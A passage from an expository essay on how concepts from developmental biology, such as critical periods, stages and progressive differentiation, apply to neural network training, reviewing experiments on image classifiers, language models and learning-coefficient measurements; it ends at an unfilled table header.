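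The strongest reason to say that embryos have an endpoint is regulation, their ability to reach the same form from different starting points. The four image classifiers that reached similar accuracy are a weak parallel. Driesch's cells needed no examples of a correct larva, whereas a damaged network normally needs more data and updates to recover. The networks that lost in-context learning also moved away from a working arrangement, though nothing had disturbed them.

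Biological development still has an endpoint in the sense that members of a species normally develop into a form in which they can reproduce. Standard training has no equivalent, but it can have local endpoints, where a particular structure or behaviour stops changing under a particular training method. In the small network with two layers, the second layer reached such an endpoint early and the first layer did not.

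Calling a whole model mature therefore means little more than that its engineers stopped training it. The word becomes useful if it comes with a prediction, for example that a given circuit will still do the same job after ten times as many steps on the same data. A researcher could have made that prediction about in-context learning in the 2023 networks at 500,000 steps, then tested it by training them longer.

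## Critical periods as a tested prediction

A critical period is an early window in which a deficit causes harm that later normal experience does not repair. In the 1960s the neuroscientists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found one in kittens. A kitten whose eye was kept closed early in life stayed largely blind in that eye after it was opened, although nothing was wrong with the eye itself. Closing both eyes for the same period did less harm than closing one, which suggests that the eyes compete for connections in the brain. People have a similar window. A child whose cataract goes untreated for too long may never see well with that eye, even after successful surgery.

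Biologists usually explain the end of a critical period by chemical changes that reduce the brain's plasticity as an animal ages. Artificial networks have no such chemistry, so they offer a way to test this explanation. If those chemical changes are necessary, a network should recover from an early deficit once its data return to normal. If learning alone can end the critical period, some of the harm should last.

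### Blurring a network's first images

Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, ran this test on image classifiers, using CIFAR-10 photographs. To imitate a cataract, they shrank each image from 32 × 32 pixels to 8 × 8 and enlarged it again, which destroyed fine detail. They varied how many epochs, or passes through the data, the blur lasted. They then trained every network for another 160 epochs on clear images.

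Networks recovered if the blur ended early. If it lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, they ended with up to three times the error of a network trained only on clear images. Their first layers also never learned to detect fine detail.

To find the most sensitive moment, the team blurred the images for 40 epochs and varied when the blur began. The blur did the most harm when it began around epoch 30, while accuracy was still rising quickly, and little or none when it began late. Biologists had found a similarly shaped curve in kittens by closing one eye for 10 to 12 days at different ages.

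Some other deficits did little lasting harm, and these results also resembled findings in animals:

| Early deficit | Lasting harm to the network | Related finding in animals |
|---|---|---|
| Blurred images | Severe | Early cataracts can impair sight for life |
| Upside-down images | Almost none | Adults adapt to goggles that invert their view |
| Labels swapped between categories | Almost none | No direct equivalent |
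| Random noise instead of images | Less than blur | Kittens raised in the dark have a longer critical period and milder deficits |

Noise did less harm than blur, even though a blurred photograph contains more information. Achille and colleagues suggest that a network trained on blurred images falsely learns that images have no fine detail, while one trained on noise learns nothing about images.

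Blur also had this effect in a second type of image classifier and in a simpler network that classified handwritten digits. The effect persisted when training used a fixed learning rate or the Adam optimizer, and it was larger in networks with more layers. Stronger weight decay made the critical period longer and less sharply defined.

Achille and colleagues concluded that critical periods can arise from the way a system processes information, without any biochemistry. This conclusion is reasonable as long as it is only about what is possible. A network can have a critical period without biochemistry, but critical periods in kittens may still depend on it. The team also said that sharing this trait does not make networks a valid model of the brain.

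### Fisher information as a measure of plasticity

Unlike a developing brain, a network does not prune its connections during training, so Achille and colleagues looked instead at how much its outputs depend on them. They used Fisher information, which has this total over all the weights:

$$\mathrm{tr}(F) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_w(y \mid x)}\big[\lVert \nabla_w \log p_w(y \mid x) \rVert^2\big]$$

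For each image *x*, the calculation draws a random label *y* from the network's predicted probabilities. It then squares the length of the gradient of that label's log probability and averages the result over images and labels. A high average means small changes to the weights would change the predictions a lot.

Total Fisher information rose steeply in the first epochs and then fell, even though accuracy was still rising slowly. It closely followed the network's sensitivity to blur. Normally the middle layers had the most Fisher information, but after 100 epochs of blur the top layers had more, and this hardly changed once the images were clear. Achille and colleagues call the ability to shift information between layers "information plasticity", and argue that the critical period ends when a network loses it.

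The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect. Two curves that each rise and fall are fairly easy to match, and the team's fit had three adjustable numbers. Fisher information can also fall simply because a classifier becomes confident, whether or not new data could still change its answers. Suppose a classifier has one weight and an input of 1, and its probability *p* of answering "yes" rises with the weight along the standard S-shaped curve. Its Fisher information is then *p*(1 − *p*), which falls from 0.25 when *p* is 0.5 to about 0.02 when *p* is 0.98.

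A stronger test is to change the Fisher information and measure the effect on accuracy. Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2020) did this in *Catastrophic Fisher Explosion*. They first trained image classifiers with learning rates 10 to 30 times below the best one. Fisher information rose sharply early in these runs, and accuracy on new images was up to 9 percentage points lower than at the best rate. They then added a term to the loss that penalized Fisher information. For one small network, accuracy was 76.9% at the best rate, 71.3% at the low rate, and 79.7% at the low rate with the penalty. The penalty had to start early to have its full benefit.

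This is good evidence that early training has lasting effects, but it suggests a different interpretation of Fisher information. Jastrzębski and colleagues treat a high early peak as a warning that the network is entering a sharp region of the loss, from which it will generalise badly, whereas Achille and colleagues treat the peak as the time of greatest plasticity. Fisher information measures how sensitive the outputs are to the weights, which is not enough on its own to establish either interpretation.

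### Why depth matters

Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, looked for the cause of critical periods in a system simple enough to solve mathematically. A deep linear network only multiplies its input by several weight matrices in sequence. A single matrix could compute the same function, so the extra layers affect how the network learns but not what it can compute.

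Their network has two pathways, A and B, which play the part of two eyes. Each has *D* layers, and their outputs add up. Let *a* and *b* be how strongly each pathway has learned some feature of the data, and let *s* be the total strength required. If the layers within a pathway all start equally strong, the equations reduce to

$$\frac{da}{dt} \propto D\,a^{\,2-2/D}\,(s-a-b)$$

with the same equation for *b*, except that the power is of *b*. The last bracket is the part of the feature that neither pathway has learned yet. With one layer, the power of *a* is zero, so both pathways learn at the same speed. With more layers, the pathway that is ahead learns faster.

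Suppose that *s* is 1, and that blocking B for a while leaves A at 0.10 and B at 0.01. When both are open again, they end up as follows:

| Layers in each pathway | Final strength of A | Final strength of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.545 | 0.455 |
| 2 | 0.909 | 0.091 |
| 4 | 0.984 | 0.016 |

A late deficit has no effect because *a* and *b* already add up to *s*, so the bracket is zero and A has nothing left to take over while B is blocked. The equations therefore produce a critical period without any ageing, even at a constant learning rate.

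The model also reproduces a finer detail from biology. In 1972 the anatomist Ray Guillery closed one eye in young animals and damaged a small patch of the other eye's retina. The closed eye later gained connections only for the part of the view that the damaged patch covered. When Kleinman and colleagues blocked pathway B and removed one feature from A, B later learned only that feature.

But the network with two pathways still gives the right output, since 0.984 and 0.016 add up to 1. The competition explains which pathway a network relies on, but not why it would perform worse. To study performance, the team gave networks 2,000 of the 10,000 entries in a table of 100 rows and 100 columns and trained them to fill in the rest. The table combined five underlying patterns, and some networks trained first on a different table that combined ten.

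A long first phase did lasting harm to networks with two layers and more harm to those with three. It did not harm networks with one layer, but only because they cannot fill gaps at all. The harm disappeared when the networks received 3,000 or 4,000 entries, and it never occurred when the first table was as simple as the second or simpler. So in this model, lasting harm requires depth and also later data scarce enough to leave several solutions open.

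Ordinary networks recover less well from early deficits. Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2022) ran the closest match to the kitten experiment in *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks*. They fed the two halves of each photograph into separate pathways of an image classifier and blurred one half early in training. If the blur lasted long enough, another 180 epochs of clear images did not restore the balance between the pathways. Units near the output responded only to the pathway that had been clear all along, and accuracy stayed lower. Networks that also had to reconstruct one source from the other were much more resilient.

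### Harm without a deficit

A network can suffer lasting harm from its early data even when nothing is wrong with them. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, trained classifiers on half of the available photographs and then on all of them. Engineers call this warm-starting, because the second phase begins from trained weights instead of random ones. It should save time, and all the images were clear. The table gives accuracy on new CIFAR-10 images:

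| Network and optimizer | Random start | Warm start |
|---|---|---|
| 18 layers, SGD | 56.2% | 51.7% |
| 18 layers, Adam | 78.0% | 74.4% |
| 3 layers, SGD | 39.0% | 37.4% |
| Logistic regression (1 layer), SGD | 40.5% | 39.6% |

Training on the smaller set for a few epochs was enough to hurt generalization. The deep networks still fitted their training images perfectly, unlike networks that lose plasticity in continual learning and can no longer fit new tasks. Ash and Adams considered the drop in generalization for logistic regression insignificant, which agrees with the finding that depth matters.

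They also tried many combinations of learning rate and batch size. Some warm-started networks then matched those with a random start, but they took about as long to train, and their final weights had little in common with those from the first phase. These networks seem to have recovered by forgetting what they learned in that phase. Shrinking all the weights towards zero and adding a little noise before the second phase repaired the problem with less computation.

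### Raising the learning rate again

Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, connected the two lines of research. Pawlak replicated the blur experiment with an 18-layer network and the original learning rate schedule, which started at 0.1 and fell by 3% per epoch, and found the same pattern of harm. Resetting the learning rate to 0.1 when the blur ended closed most of the gap. In a warm-starting experiment that began with only 1,000 images, the same reset closed the gap completely.

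The learning rate schedule helps to explain this. The rate keeps falling while the images are blurred, and after 60 epochs it is 0.97⁶⁰, or about 16%, of its starting value. Every network gets 160 epochs of clear images, but one that first had 60 epochs of blur trains on them at about a sixth of the learning rate of one that had none.

A falling learning rate cannot be the whole explanation, because Achille and colleagues also found lasting harm with a fixed learning rate and with Adam. But their fixed rate was 0.001, one fiftieth of the starting rate in their main experiment. The fixed-rate result therefore shows that the harm does not require a falling rate, but not that it would survive a high one.

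Other results support this reading. *A study on the plasticity of neural networks* (Berariu, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) found that warm-starting did harm at constant learning rates with the optimizers SGD, Adam and RMSprop. Making the rate ten times larger in the second phase removed much of the harm. Pawlak found that restarting at a low learning rate can make things worse. Restarting at 0.001 after 40 epochs of blur widened the gap, because the original schedule would still have had the rate at about 0.03.

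A fixed learning rate can also have less effect as training goes on. Normalisation layers cancel out the size of the weights before them, so the effect of a step depends on how large it is relative to those weights. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, call this relative step size the effective learning rate. If the weights double in size, it falls to a quarter with SGD and to half with Adam. Lyle and colleagues closed the warm-starting gap on CIFAR-10 by raising the learning rate again, but to get the full benefit they also had to stop the weights from growing.

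The findings are therefore compatible. Ordinary further training does not repair the harm from early blur, whether the learning rate falls or stays low, but a large enough increase in the rate repairs most of it. Repeating the fixed-rate and Adam experiments with a much higher rate after the blur would test this directly.

Resets left a small gap after blur, and Pawlak reports that they helped less when only some categories of image had been corrupted. Networks kept confusing those categories with others, which is easy to miss when looking only at overall accuracy. Pawlak's tests also complicate the comparison of blur with noise, because noise added to the photographs did more harm than blur at moderate strength but less at high strength. Changes in brightness did no harm.

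### Learning a second language late

Language offers a separate test. People who start learning a second language after childhood usually end up less fluent than those who start early. Adults who emigrate mostly keep their first language, while children who emigrate can lose it. If learning alone produces these effects, language models should show them too.

In *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 and RoBERTa models, each with roughly 130 million weights, on pairs of languages. The main experiments paired English with German or Finnish and used 600 million tokens of each language.

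| Order of training | Second language | First language |
|---|---|---|
| Both mixed from the start | Baseline | Kept |
| First, then second | As good as the baseline or better | Almost all forgotten |
| First, then both mixed | Better than with the second alone for RoBERTa, worse for GPT-2 | Kept |
| First, then second with a penalty on weight change | Much worse | Partly kept |

Without the penalty, the models differed from people in both respects. Starting the second language late did not make the models worse at it, and long training on the first language did not keep them from losing it. Even eight times as many passes through each language's training data did not produce the human pattern.

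The penalty is a technique called elastic weight consolidation, which resists changes to the weights that mattered most for the first language, as measured by Fisher information. A single weight shows the trade-off. Suppose that 0 is its best value for the first language and 1 for the second. If the loss is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(w-1)^2 + \tfrac{k}{2}w^2$$

the weight settles at 1/(1 + *k*). Without a penalty, *k* is 0 and the weight moves all the way to 1. With *k* = 1 it stops halfway, and with *k* = 9 it only reaches 0.1. Constantinescu and colleagues chose a strength that left their models about equally good at both languages. This shows that one loss of plasticity can produce both human effects, but the researchers had to impose that loss.

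They conclude that critical periods are not an inevitable result of learning, and that their experiments are consistent with an inborn cause in people but do not prove one. They acknowledge an important caveat, which is that they restarted the learning rate for the second language, as engineers normally do. This may have hidden a critical period, since a similar restart repaired most of the harm in Pawlak's image classifiers.

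Speech models gave a similar result. In *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?*, Koga, Kando and Miyao (2025) trained models on recordings of adults talking to small children, switching to a second language after 5,000 to 120,000 steps. Models that switched later were generally as good or better at telling apart the sounds of the second language, and they forgot more of the first. But every model with a first language did worse on the second than models trained only on the second.

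Newer experiments without a restart suggest the opposite. In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, Harwani and Zheng (2026) trained language models with 100 million to 1 billion weights, keeping the learning rate constant after a short warm-up. In the first half of training, some models trained on English and others on code, mathematics, German or Finnish. In the second half, all of them trained on English for three quarters of the steps. At every size, the models that had not started with English ended with a higher loss on English.

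These models also differ in how much English they were trained on. English made up 87.5% of all training for the models that started with it and 37.5% for the others. Harwani and Zheng believe the second half was long enough for the amount to stop mattering. They may be right, but a comparison with equal amounts would be more convincing. In separate tests on small image classifiers, early training on random labels harmed narrow networks but hardly affected wide ones. Width may not always protect a network, since Berariu and colleagues still found a clear warm-starting gap in very wide and deep networks.

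Early data can also have lasting benefits. In *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (2026), training on abstract data improved a language model's question answering most when it came before the ordinary text. It helped less in the middle of training and brought no average gain after the ordinary text, even at the best learning rate tested. Plantinga and colleagues likewise attribute the traces of a forgotten language in their speech models to entrenched early learning, not to a timed loss of plasticity.

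### Which parts of the concept carry over

The critical period does fairly well on the four questions that test whether an idea makes a prediction or only supplies a new name. It implied something engineers did not expect in 2017, when they generally thought earlier training on a similar task helped. Researchers had argued since the 1980s that learning itself can make a network harder to change, but that gave no particular reason to expect blurred images to do lasting harm and upside-down ones to do none.

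It is less clear whether anyone stated the prediction in advance. The animal results were decades old, so nobody could have adjusted them to suit the networks. But Achille and colleagues published their choice of deficits together with the outcomes, so there is no earlier record of what they expected. The prediction could have failed, and it did for second languages, at least with a restarted learning rate.

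Engineers had no standard name for the effect in 2017. Lyle and colleagues now use "primacy bias" for all the ways early data make a network worse at later tasks, including critical periods and warm-starting. That term describes the effect without referring to biology, so the comparison with animals was probably more useful for finding the effect than it is for describing it now.

Two parts of the biological concept of a critical period apply well to image classifiers. The classifiers are most sensitive to deficits early in training, and the harm depends on the type of deficit, although the ranking of deficits by harm can change with their strength.

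The harm is easier to reverse in a neural network than in an animal. An engineer can undo most of it, and in some cases all of it, by changing one number. Biologists have partly restored plasticity in adult rodents with drugs or long periods of darkness, but there is no comparably simple way to reverse a lazy eye in a person.

The predictable timing does not carry over to networks either. A kitten's window closes within a fairly predictable range of ages, though darkness can delay it, so a biologist who knows a kitten's age can say roughly how much harm a closed eye will do. In a network, the timing depends on the learning rate, the weight decay and the architecture, all of which engineers choose, so they have to measure the harm from a deficit in each new network. *One Period to Rule Them All* (2025) points out that earlier research showed that critical periods come early but did not identify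 the epoch, and proposes a way to detect it during training.

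## Stages and progressive differentiation as tested predictions

Besides critical periods, which concern lasting damage, there are two developmental ideas about order, that broad distinctions form before fine ones and that development passes through stages. Both hold for at least some networks, but in each case the prediction may be due to a mathematical theory of learning rather than to the comparison with biology.

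### Broad distinctions before fine ones

Children usually learn broad categories before fine ones, and simulated networks can do the same. In one early simulation, a network learning about living things first separated animals from plants, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally the individual kinds. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) worked out why in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, using a deep linear network, the type that later helped explain the effects of early deficits. The network takes an item, such as a canary, and predicts its properties by applying two weight matrices in turn.

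The theory divides what the network has to learn into modes. Each mode links a contrast between items, such as animals versus plants, to the properties that go with it, such as moving versus having roots. The strength of a mode, *s*, measures how much of the data it accounts for. If the network starts with a small amount *a*₀ of a mode, then at time *t* it has

$$a(t) = \frac{s\,e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau} - 1 + s/a_0}$$

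where τ is a time constant that depends on the learning rate and the number of examples. Setting *a*(*t*) to *s*/2 gives the time at which the network has learned half of the mode:

$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\tau}{2s}\,\ln\frac{s-a_0}{a_0}$$

The table below gives the times for *a*₀ = 0.01. The last column comes from the corresponding formula for a network with a single weight matrix.

| Strength of the mode | Half learned, two matrices | Half learned, one matrix |
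|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.75τ | 0.69τ |
| 1 | 2.30τ | 0.68τ |

The deep network learns the strong mode about three times as fast as the weak one, while the shallow network learns both at once. So the order of learning depends on depth as well as on the data.

Broad distinctions tend to be strong because they involve more items and more properties. For example, a dataset might cover a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four grow, the animals move, the plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own, such as flying or swimming. The animal–plant mode has a strength of √3, or about 1.73, and the bird–fish mode has a strength of 1.

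The theory also explains how a learner can come to believe something it was never taught, as children sometimes do when they think worms have bones. In the example, the network learns that a salmon is an animal before it learns that a salmon is not a bird, so for a while it partly expects salmon to fly. If every mode starts at 0.01, the network's estimate that salmon fly rises to about 0.3 and then falls back to zero, although the data never change. Saxe and colleagues proved that a shallow network never makes this kind of mistake.

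Psychologists already knew about these patterns in children, so explaining them does not test the theory. A better test would use data in which the broadest distinction is not the strongest, because the developmental idea predicts that broad distinctions are learned first, while the theory predicts that strong ones are. If the example had two more features, each scored +1 for the canary, −1 for the salmon and 0 for the plants, the bird–fish mode would have a strength of √5, or about 2.24. The network should then learn to tell birds from fish before it learns to tell animals from plants. Saxe and colleagues describe the general case, in which middle-level categories are learned first if they differ enough from each other.

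The theory also lacks the narrowing of options that occurs as cells differentiate. In the deep linear network, each mode grows independently, so learning one distinction never prevents the network from learning another.

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, count deep linear networks among the field's solvable settings, which they liken to the hydrogen atom in physics. They propose a "learning mechanics" that would be the physics of deep learning, with interpretability as its biology. Under that division, progressive differentiation in networks is a physics result. It is exact only for linear networks that start with small weights and learn from nearly uncorrelated inputs, but within those limits it predicts when each distinction will form, which embryology does not do.

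### Measuring how degenerate a solution is

The loss often falls too smoothly to show where one stage of training ends and the next begins. One alternative is the local learning coefficient (LLC), which measures how degenerate the loss is around the current weights. The loss is degenerate where the weights can change in many ways without affecting it.

To define the LLC, take all the nearby weight settings whose loss is within a small amount ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, so does the volume of this set, roughly in proportion to ε raised to some power. That power is the LLC. Three toy losses with two weights show how it works:

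| Loss | LLC | How much the volume shrinks if ε falls 100-fold |
|---|---|---|
| *w*₁² + *w*₂² | 1 | 100-fold |
| (*w*₁ + *w*₂)² | ½ | 10-fold |
| *w*₁⁴ | ¼ | About 3-fold |

In the first case, the data determine both weights. In the second, they determine only the sum, so one weight can rise while the other falls. In the third, *w*₂ has no effect, and small changes in *w*₁ barely change the loss. A solution with a low LLC is therefore simple in the sense that the data constrain few directions.

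Nobody can compute this volume for a real network, so researchers estimate the LLC by sampling. They take noisy training steps from a checkpoint, with a penalty for moving too far from it, and measure how much the loss rises on average. When a solution is more degenerate, low loss is easier to find nearby, so the estimate is lower. Strictly, the LLC is defined only at a minimum of the loss, and most checkpoints are not at one.

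### Five stages in a small transformer

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) tracked the LLC through the training of a language model with two layers and about 3 million weights. The rainbow serpent later came from the same model. They smoothed the LLC curve, calculated its slope against the logarithm of training time, and put a boundary wherever the slope came close to zero, which gave five stages. They then looked for changes in the model's behaviour and internal parts.

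| Stage | Steps | What other measurements showed |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | Predictions approached the best possible from the current token alone |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | The model began to use token positions and learned common phrases of three or four tokens |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads began to form |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed, and the model began to learn from its context |
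| LM5 | 17,000 onwards | No significant change found |

The stage boundaries came from the LLC alone, so the other measurements could have failed to match them. The model's predictions were most like those of a table of token pairs almost exactly at the first boundary. The previous-token heads matched the boundaries less closely, because they kept strengthening through both LM3 and LM4. The heads that later formed the induction circuit had also begun to work together during LM2, before any change in what they attended to. Training runs with other seeds gave similar stages.

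Hoogland and colleagues also found five stages in a second model, a small transformer that learns to fit a straight-line relationship from examples in its input. The model first learned to ignore the examples, then to use them, and later became worse at handling unusually large inputs. Standard measures of curvature did not show clear boundaries between stages in this model, so the LLC adds information beyond those measures.

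This is good evidence that the LLC detects real changes, but weaker evidence for stages. Something is usually changing during training, so a researcher who searches a given stretch for a change will often find one. It would help to know how often randomly placed boundaries match the other measurements equally well. The researchers also acknowledge that, despite their paper's title, they have not yet established a causal link between degeneracy and development.

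The LLC also fell during LM3 and two stages of the second model, which means the solution became simpler. In the second model, this may be partly because many weights in the normalisation layers went to zero. No theory of how networks develop accounted for these falls.

### A theory of a different learner

Hoogland and colleagues mention Waddington among their motivations, but they took their method from singular learning theory. The researchers who coined "developmental interpretability" took the name and their interest in stages from biology, but they now reserve the term for a specific procedure. They replace gradient descent with an idealised Bayesian learner, use singular learning theory to predict what that learner would do, and look for the same behaviour in ordinary training. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), therefore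 lists the study of models "across time" as a separate approach.

A Bayesian learner assigns a probability to every possible setting of the weights and updates these probabilities with each new example. As in the earlier comparison of a general solution with a specialised one, most of the probability can move suddenly from a simple solution to a more complex one as examples accumulate. The switch comes when

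$$\frac{n}{\ln n} = \frac{\text{difference in LLC}}{\text{difference in loss}}$$

where *n* is the number of examples. In that comparison, the LLCs differed by 40 and the losses by 0.05. The right-hand side is therefore 800, and the switch comes at about 7,100 examples.

One objection is that gradient descent doesn't learn like this. It has one setting of the weights at a time and must move in small steps, whereas a Bayesian learner's probability can shift to a distant region without passing through anything in between. *Math for AI safety* (2026) accepts that the theory is exact for Bayesian learning but doesn't apply directly to stochastic gradient descent. It adds that the two are closer than they seem, because Khan and Rue derived gradient descent as an approximation to a Bayesian rule. But that approximation tracks only a single central point, so it leaves out the jumps between distant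 regions that are supposed to produce stages.

A more modest reply uses the theory only for measurement. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) treats the neighbourhood of each checkpoint as a separate small Bayesian model. The local learning coefficient (LLC) then describes the network at that checkpoint regardless of how training got there. But this approach gives up predicting where training will go next. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) raises but leaves open the question of whether the geometry that guides a Bayesian learner could also explain the path of gradient descent, although there are proofs for some simple models.

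### Predictions in reinforcement learning

Even without a proof, researchers can derive a prediction for the idealised learner and check it on a real network. Elliott and colleagues did this for the agent that learns to find cheese on a grid. They extended the theory to reinforcement learning by replacing the loss with regret, the gap between the agent's expected score and the best possible one. They predicted that regret would drop suddenly between plateaus, and that the LLC would rise at each drop.

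The second prediction is more informative than the first, because other researchers had already seen reinforcement learning happen in stages. The LLC rose as predicted, averaging about 28 across 25 agents while they drifted up and left, 126 while they headed reliably for the corner, and 329 once they went straight to the cheese. It could have stayed level or fallen, although earlier studies of other small networks had reported similar rises.

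The stages were less fixed than those of an embryo, which can't skip the stage at which it folds inward. With some settings for how much distant rewards counted and how often the cheese was in the corner, agents went straight from the first phase to the last. The LLC also fell gradually during the last phase while the agent's behaviour hardly changed, much as it had in the language model. The theory allows for this, since a simpler solution with the same regret is always preferable, but the predictions did not include it.

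### Does the measure work in a larger model?

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, tested whether geometry reveals which parts of a model matter. They studied how Pythia-1B closes nested brackets, using all 154 of its public checkpoints. They first identified the 26 attention heads and other components that contribute most to this task by removing components and measuring how the predictions changed. Then they measured the geometry around each of the 144 components separately.

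When a component's Fisher information rose or fell between checkpoints, the effect of removing that component tended to change in the same direction, with a typical correlation of 0.51. But the correlation between each component's Fisher information and the typical removal effect across the whole model was almost as high, at 0.50. Most of the agreement therefore reflects a trend that the components share, and is weak evidence of when a particular component takes on its function.

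Ji and colleagues also estimated how many directions the data constrain in each component, a measure closer to the LLC. This count followed changes in importance fairly well for components outside the bracket circuit (0.47) but hardly at all for those inside it (0.09). They explain that a component in the circuit grows stronger along directions that are already constrained, so the count does not rise.

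The standard method of estimating the LLC had a more basic problem. Its noisy steps moved each weight by several times its normal size, which changed the model's predictions, so the samples no longer described the trained network. A penalty strong enough to prevent this left almost no information about the loss. On brackets in natural text, the match between geometry and importance at the end of training dropped from 0.64 to 0.16. These results come from one model and one task, but they are a reason to be cautious about stages found in large models with the standard method.

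### Stages calculated from a grammar

Parley (2026) predicted stages without using singular learning theory or biology in *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside–Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*. The network was trained on sentences from an artificial grammar with three levels of rules, where each symbol expands into two or three symbols on the next level. Its task was to predict the last token of a sentence.

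Parley calculated the loss at the early plateaus from two numbers: *v*, the number of symbols on each level, and *f*, the fraction of possible combinations that the grammar allows. Here *v* = 8 and *f* = ¼. If the network knows that the last three tokens form a group, the two it can see leave about *vf* = 2 candidates for the third, and the loss is

$$\ln(vf) = \ln 2 \approx 0.69$$

But early in training, the network can't tell whether the sentence ends in a group of three or a group of two. The second possibility adds another two candidates, some of which overlap with the first two, so the expected loss is

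$$\ln(vf) + (1-f)\ln 2 \approx 1.21$$

The network's loss settled near 1.21 and later fell to about 0.69. Further drops followed as the network learned the higher levels of the grammar. Parley also trained simple classifiers to read the grammar's hidden symbols from the network's internal activity. Each symbol became readable at the stage when the network needed it to reach that stage's loss.

This is the most demanding test of stages here, because the grammar fixes the loss at the early plateaus, and a different measured loss would have refuted the calculation. The calculation doesn't predict how long each plateau will last, which Parley leaves open. It also requires knowing the grammar that produced the data, and nobody has such a grammar for ordinary text. Still, the network used local patterns first and wider context later, as the small language model did in LM1 to LM4, and the structure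 of the data was enough to explain why.

### Suppressing a structure as it forms

Saphra's claim about leftovers needs a different kind of test. Besides leftovers, *Interpretability Creationism* lists side effects of training, features that depend on earlier ones, and features that compete with each other. Observing training can suggest which of these a structure is, but Saphra points out that causal claims require interventions.

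Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, including Saphra, carried one out in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023). They studied BERT, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words. During a steep drop in the loss, some of its attention heads abruptly specialised in grammatical links, such as the one between an adjective and its noun. Soon afterwards, the model became much better at recognising grammatical sentences. But across training runs with different random seeds, models with more of this specialisation were not better at grammar, so the specialisation might have been a side effect.

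To find out, the team added a loss term that penalised attention between grammatically linked words in some runs and rewarded it in others. The table gives averages over three seeds after 100,000 steps.

| Treatment of the structure | Loss | Language tasks after fine-tuning | Grammar test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
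| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Penalising the structure throughout training made the model worse at grammar, which counts against the idea that the structure is only a side effect. Yet rewarding it did not improve grammar and did a lot of harm elsewhere. Chen and colleagues conclude that the structure competes with another useful strategy, which appeared earlier when they suppressed the structure. Briefly delaying the structure let the model benefit from both, but the gain was small and no longer significant after longer training.

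Timing mattered more when the delay was longer. Lifting the penalty at around 6,000 steps, while the other strategy was taking hold, produced the worst models. When the penalty lasted well beyond that point, the grammatical heads never had their usual burst of growth. The researchers compare this to the end of a critical period.

The experiment is like switching off a gene for part of an embryo's development, and in both cases the treatment may affect more than its target. Grammatically linked words also often occur together. Saphra's example is "football match", in which each word helps to predict the other whether or not the model represents grammar. The penalty makes it harder for the model to use such pairs too. Penalising attention to equally helpful words with no grammatical link would show whether the effect comes from suppressing grammar or from suppressing useful word pairs in general.

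Evolutionary biology raised the good question of whether the structure might be useless, and supplied the term "spandrel" for a by-product that looks important. The idea of looking for the answer by suppressing the structure early came mainly from machine learning research on how networks learn simple strategies and miss better ones.

*Patterning* has since intervened on the training data instead of the loss, using singular learning theory to choose which examples to change. Its changes lasted for the whole run, so it did not test timing. Elliott and colleagues suggest applying the method to reinforcement learning.

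Neither experiment found a vestige, which is a structure that a network needs early in training but can lose at the end without harm. Penalising the grammatical heads only late in training, after the model has learned its grammar, would be a simple way to look for one.

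## Developmental terms that rename known phenomena

Looking for critical periods and stages gave researchers something to measure. Other developmental terms mostly rename results researchers already had, and their biological meanings can suggest more than anyone has found. AI researchers were warning each other about such names long before anyone compared neural networks to embryos.

### Old warnings about suggestive names

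In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised AI researchers for naming parts of their programs after abilities they hoped the programs would have, and called these names "wishful mnemonics". In a passage quoted in Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), he advised a researcher whose main loop is called UNDERSTAND to rename it G0034, then see whether anyone still believes it implements some part of understanding. Mitchell grants that experts may use such words as shorthand, but thinks the shorthand can shape how those experts see their systems.

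*Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) describes two related habits. One is the "suggestive definition", which gives a technical meaning to a word whose everyday meaning implies claims nobody has argued for. Later papers must then adopt the word or replace it, and either choice confuses readers. The other is using a term that already has a precise meaning to refer to something else. Lipton and Steinhardt still allow analogies, and they praise the paper that introduced dropout, a method that switches off random units during training, for confining a long comparison with sexual reproduction to a section headed "Motivation".

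Most criticism from the past two years concerns words for human abilities. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) traces this criticism to the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who warned in 1985 that human-like terms mislead people who lose control of their connotations. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) is more relevant here because it objects to a biological term. It argues that the name "artificial neuron" wrongly gave a number inside a network the same status as a biological neuron, which is a real object that scientists can measure. The name encouraged researchers to expect a readable meaning in each artificial neuron. It did less harm because they could test that expectation, and they found that many artificial neurons respond to several unrelated things.

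The table applies the four questions for telling a prediction from a new name to seven developmental terms.

| Term | Existing technical name | What the biological word adds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
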